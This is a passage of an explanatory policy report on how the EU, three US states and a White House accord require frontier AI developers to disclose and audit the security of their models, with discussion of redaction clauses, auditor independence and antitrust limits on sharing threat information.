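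It is unclear how many developers had to answer the security questions. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, but Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but by 12 October Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) had reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic.

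A developer that sends a misleading reply to the documents, which were titled "Simple request for information", can be fined. The maximum fine for inadequate security is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

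If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and the act allows it to request source code. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. As of early December, the Commission had announced no fines or findings from the requests. Because a request does not imply wrongdoing, the lack of announcements is not evidence of good or bad security.

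### State laws and their redaction clauses

The United States has no equivalent federal law, but three states regulate developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit |
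|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin a year later | 72 hours | Every year |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer make redactions "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or those needed to comply with other laws. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and must keep the redacted text for five years.

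The other two states copied this clause almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe the character and justification of "such redaction", with the same limit. New York goes further by requiring frameworks to describe the developer's practices "in detail". Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far less than the EU's maximum for a large company.

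All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. They count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or fits another part of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer that discovered a spy had copied its best model might therefore not have to report the theft. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers have five days to report a serious breach that involves the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

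A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have made audits mandatory starting in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law left out this requirement, and New York's RAISE Act does not require audits either. New York's lawmakers replaced much of their bill with text similar to California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Akerman argues that without mandatory audits, both states lack a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

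Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and whatever else it reasonably needs. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to work at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

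Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the full report. The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a developer could pass with a framework that promises little and would not stop a capable thief.

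The audit plan drew objections before it became law. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, saw nothing in an early version to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct audits and how to protect proprietary information. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

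### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, and have a board committee oversee the work. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a further commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

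The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government has not appointed a common auditor or specified a testing method. Two companies could therefore both claim to have passed an audit after very different examinations. Under OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, access already varies widely from one assessor to the next.

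When the signatories met officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees aim to meet by the same January date. The accord emphasises models that misbehave or break into other systems, so an auditor could fulfil it without examining how well a company protects its weights.

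The federal government also keeps some of its expectations secret. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't design its security to meet them, and outsiders can't build open-source tools to test for compliance.

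### Who should see what

The public, a regulator and an auditor can each check different things, and sharing information with each carries a different risk.

| Recipient | What it can check | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Published code, and whether a developer's stated policy is sensible and consistent with known incidents | Nothing more, because thieves can already read what the public reads |
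| A regulator | Full documents if the law provides them, and how one developer compares with others | Confidential documents from many developers at once |
| An auditor under contract | The real settings, logs and machines, as far as its access allows | Whatever its staff copy or remember |

Regulators attract thieves because they collect many companies' secrets in one place. In 2016, hackers broke into the system that companies use to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They took unpublished earnings results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. An AI regulator that held the network layouts of several developers would be a more attractive target. The regulator could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the developers' offices instead of keeping copies.

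An auditor who works on site takes away less confidential information, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the hope of being hired again may give the auditor a reason to favor the developer.

Redaction clauses make it easy to hide weak security. A developer can truthfully state in its framework that it limits outgoing data, then black out the figure to protect "cybersecurity", even if the limit is far too high to delay a thief. All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but a regulator who has seen only the redacted version would have trouble proving that this statement was misleading.

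Full disclosure would give thieves the alarm thresholds, the exceptions to each rule and the names of staff who can approve access. Few members of the public could judge whether a threshold was right. A known gap may also take months to close, especially if it is in hardware, and anyone could exploit it in the meantime.

The case against full disclosure to the public is convincing, but it is much weaker for disclosure to a regulator or auditor with a duty of confidentiality. The EU's arrangement is therefore better designed than the American ones, if the AI Office can keep the documents safe and has enough experts to understand them. Illinois could come close to the EU's arrangement by giving officials the unredacted audit report, which its law already exempts from public-records requests. Developers could also tell the public which kind of attacker they aim to stop, for instance by naming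 one of RAND's security levels, without revealing any of their security settings.

### What rivals may tell each other

Developers that exchange security information must also obey antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, mainly under section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Neither provision prohibits rivals from warning each other about attacks. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and very different from prices or business plans.

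The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of an attack, or defences against one, for security purposes. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it with short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026, so companies can't treat the exemption as permanent. Even without it, an exchange is unlawful only if it harms competition, which a warning about a malicious software package rarely does.

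An OpenAI engineer could therefore send Anthropic the hash of a malicious package, the address it sends stolen keys to, and a rule for detecting it. The two companies would run a serious risk if they discussed future prices, how many chips each planned to buy, or when each would release its next model. An incident report can contain such details by accident, so confidential exchanges such as SAFE need someone to remove those details before competitors read the report.

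Under antitrust law, agreements to act together are riskier than exchanges of facts. If several developers agreed to delay their next models until their security improved, they might argue that the delay protected the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. A joint security standard is easier to defend if any company can help write it, adoption is voluntary, and members set their own release dates.

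The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. Because it is not a law, it does not exempt the agreements they make at those meetings from antitrust law.
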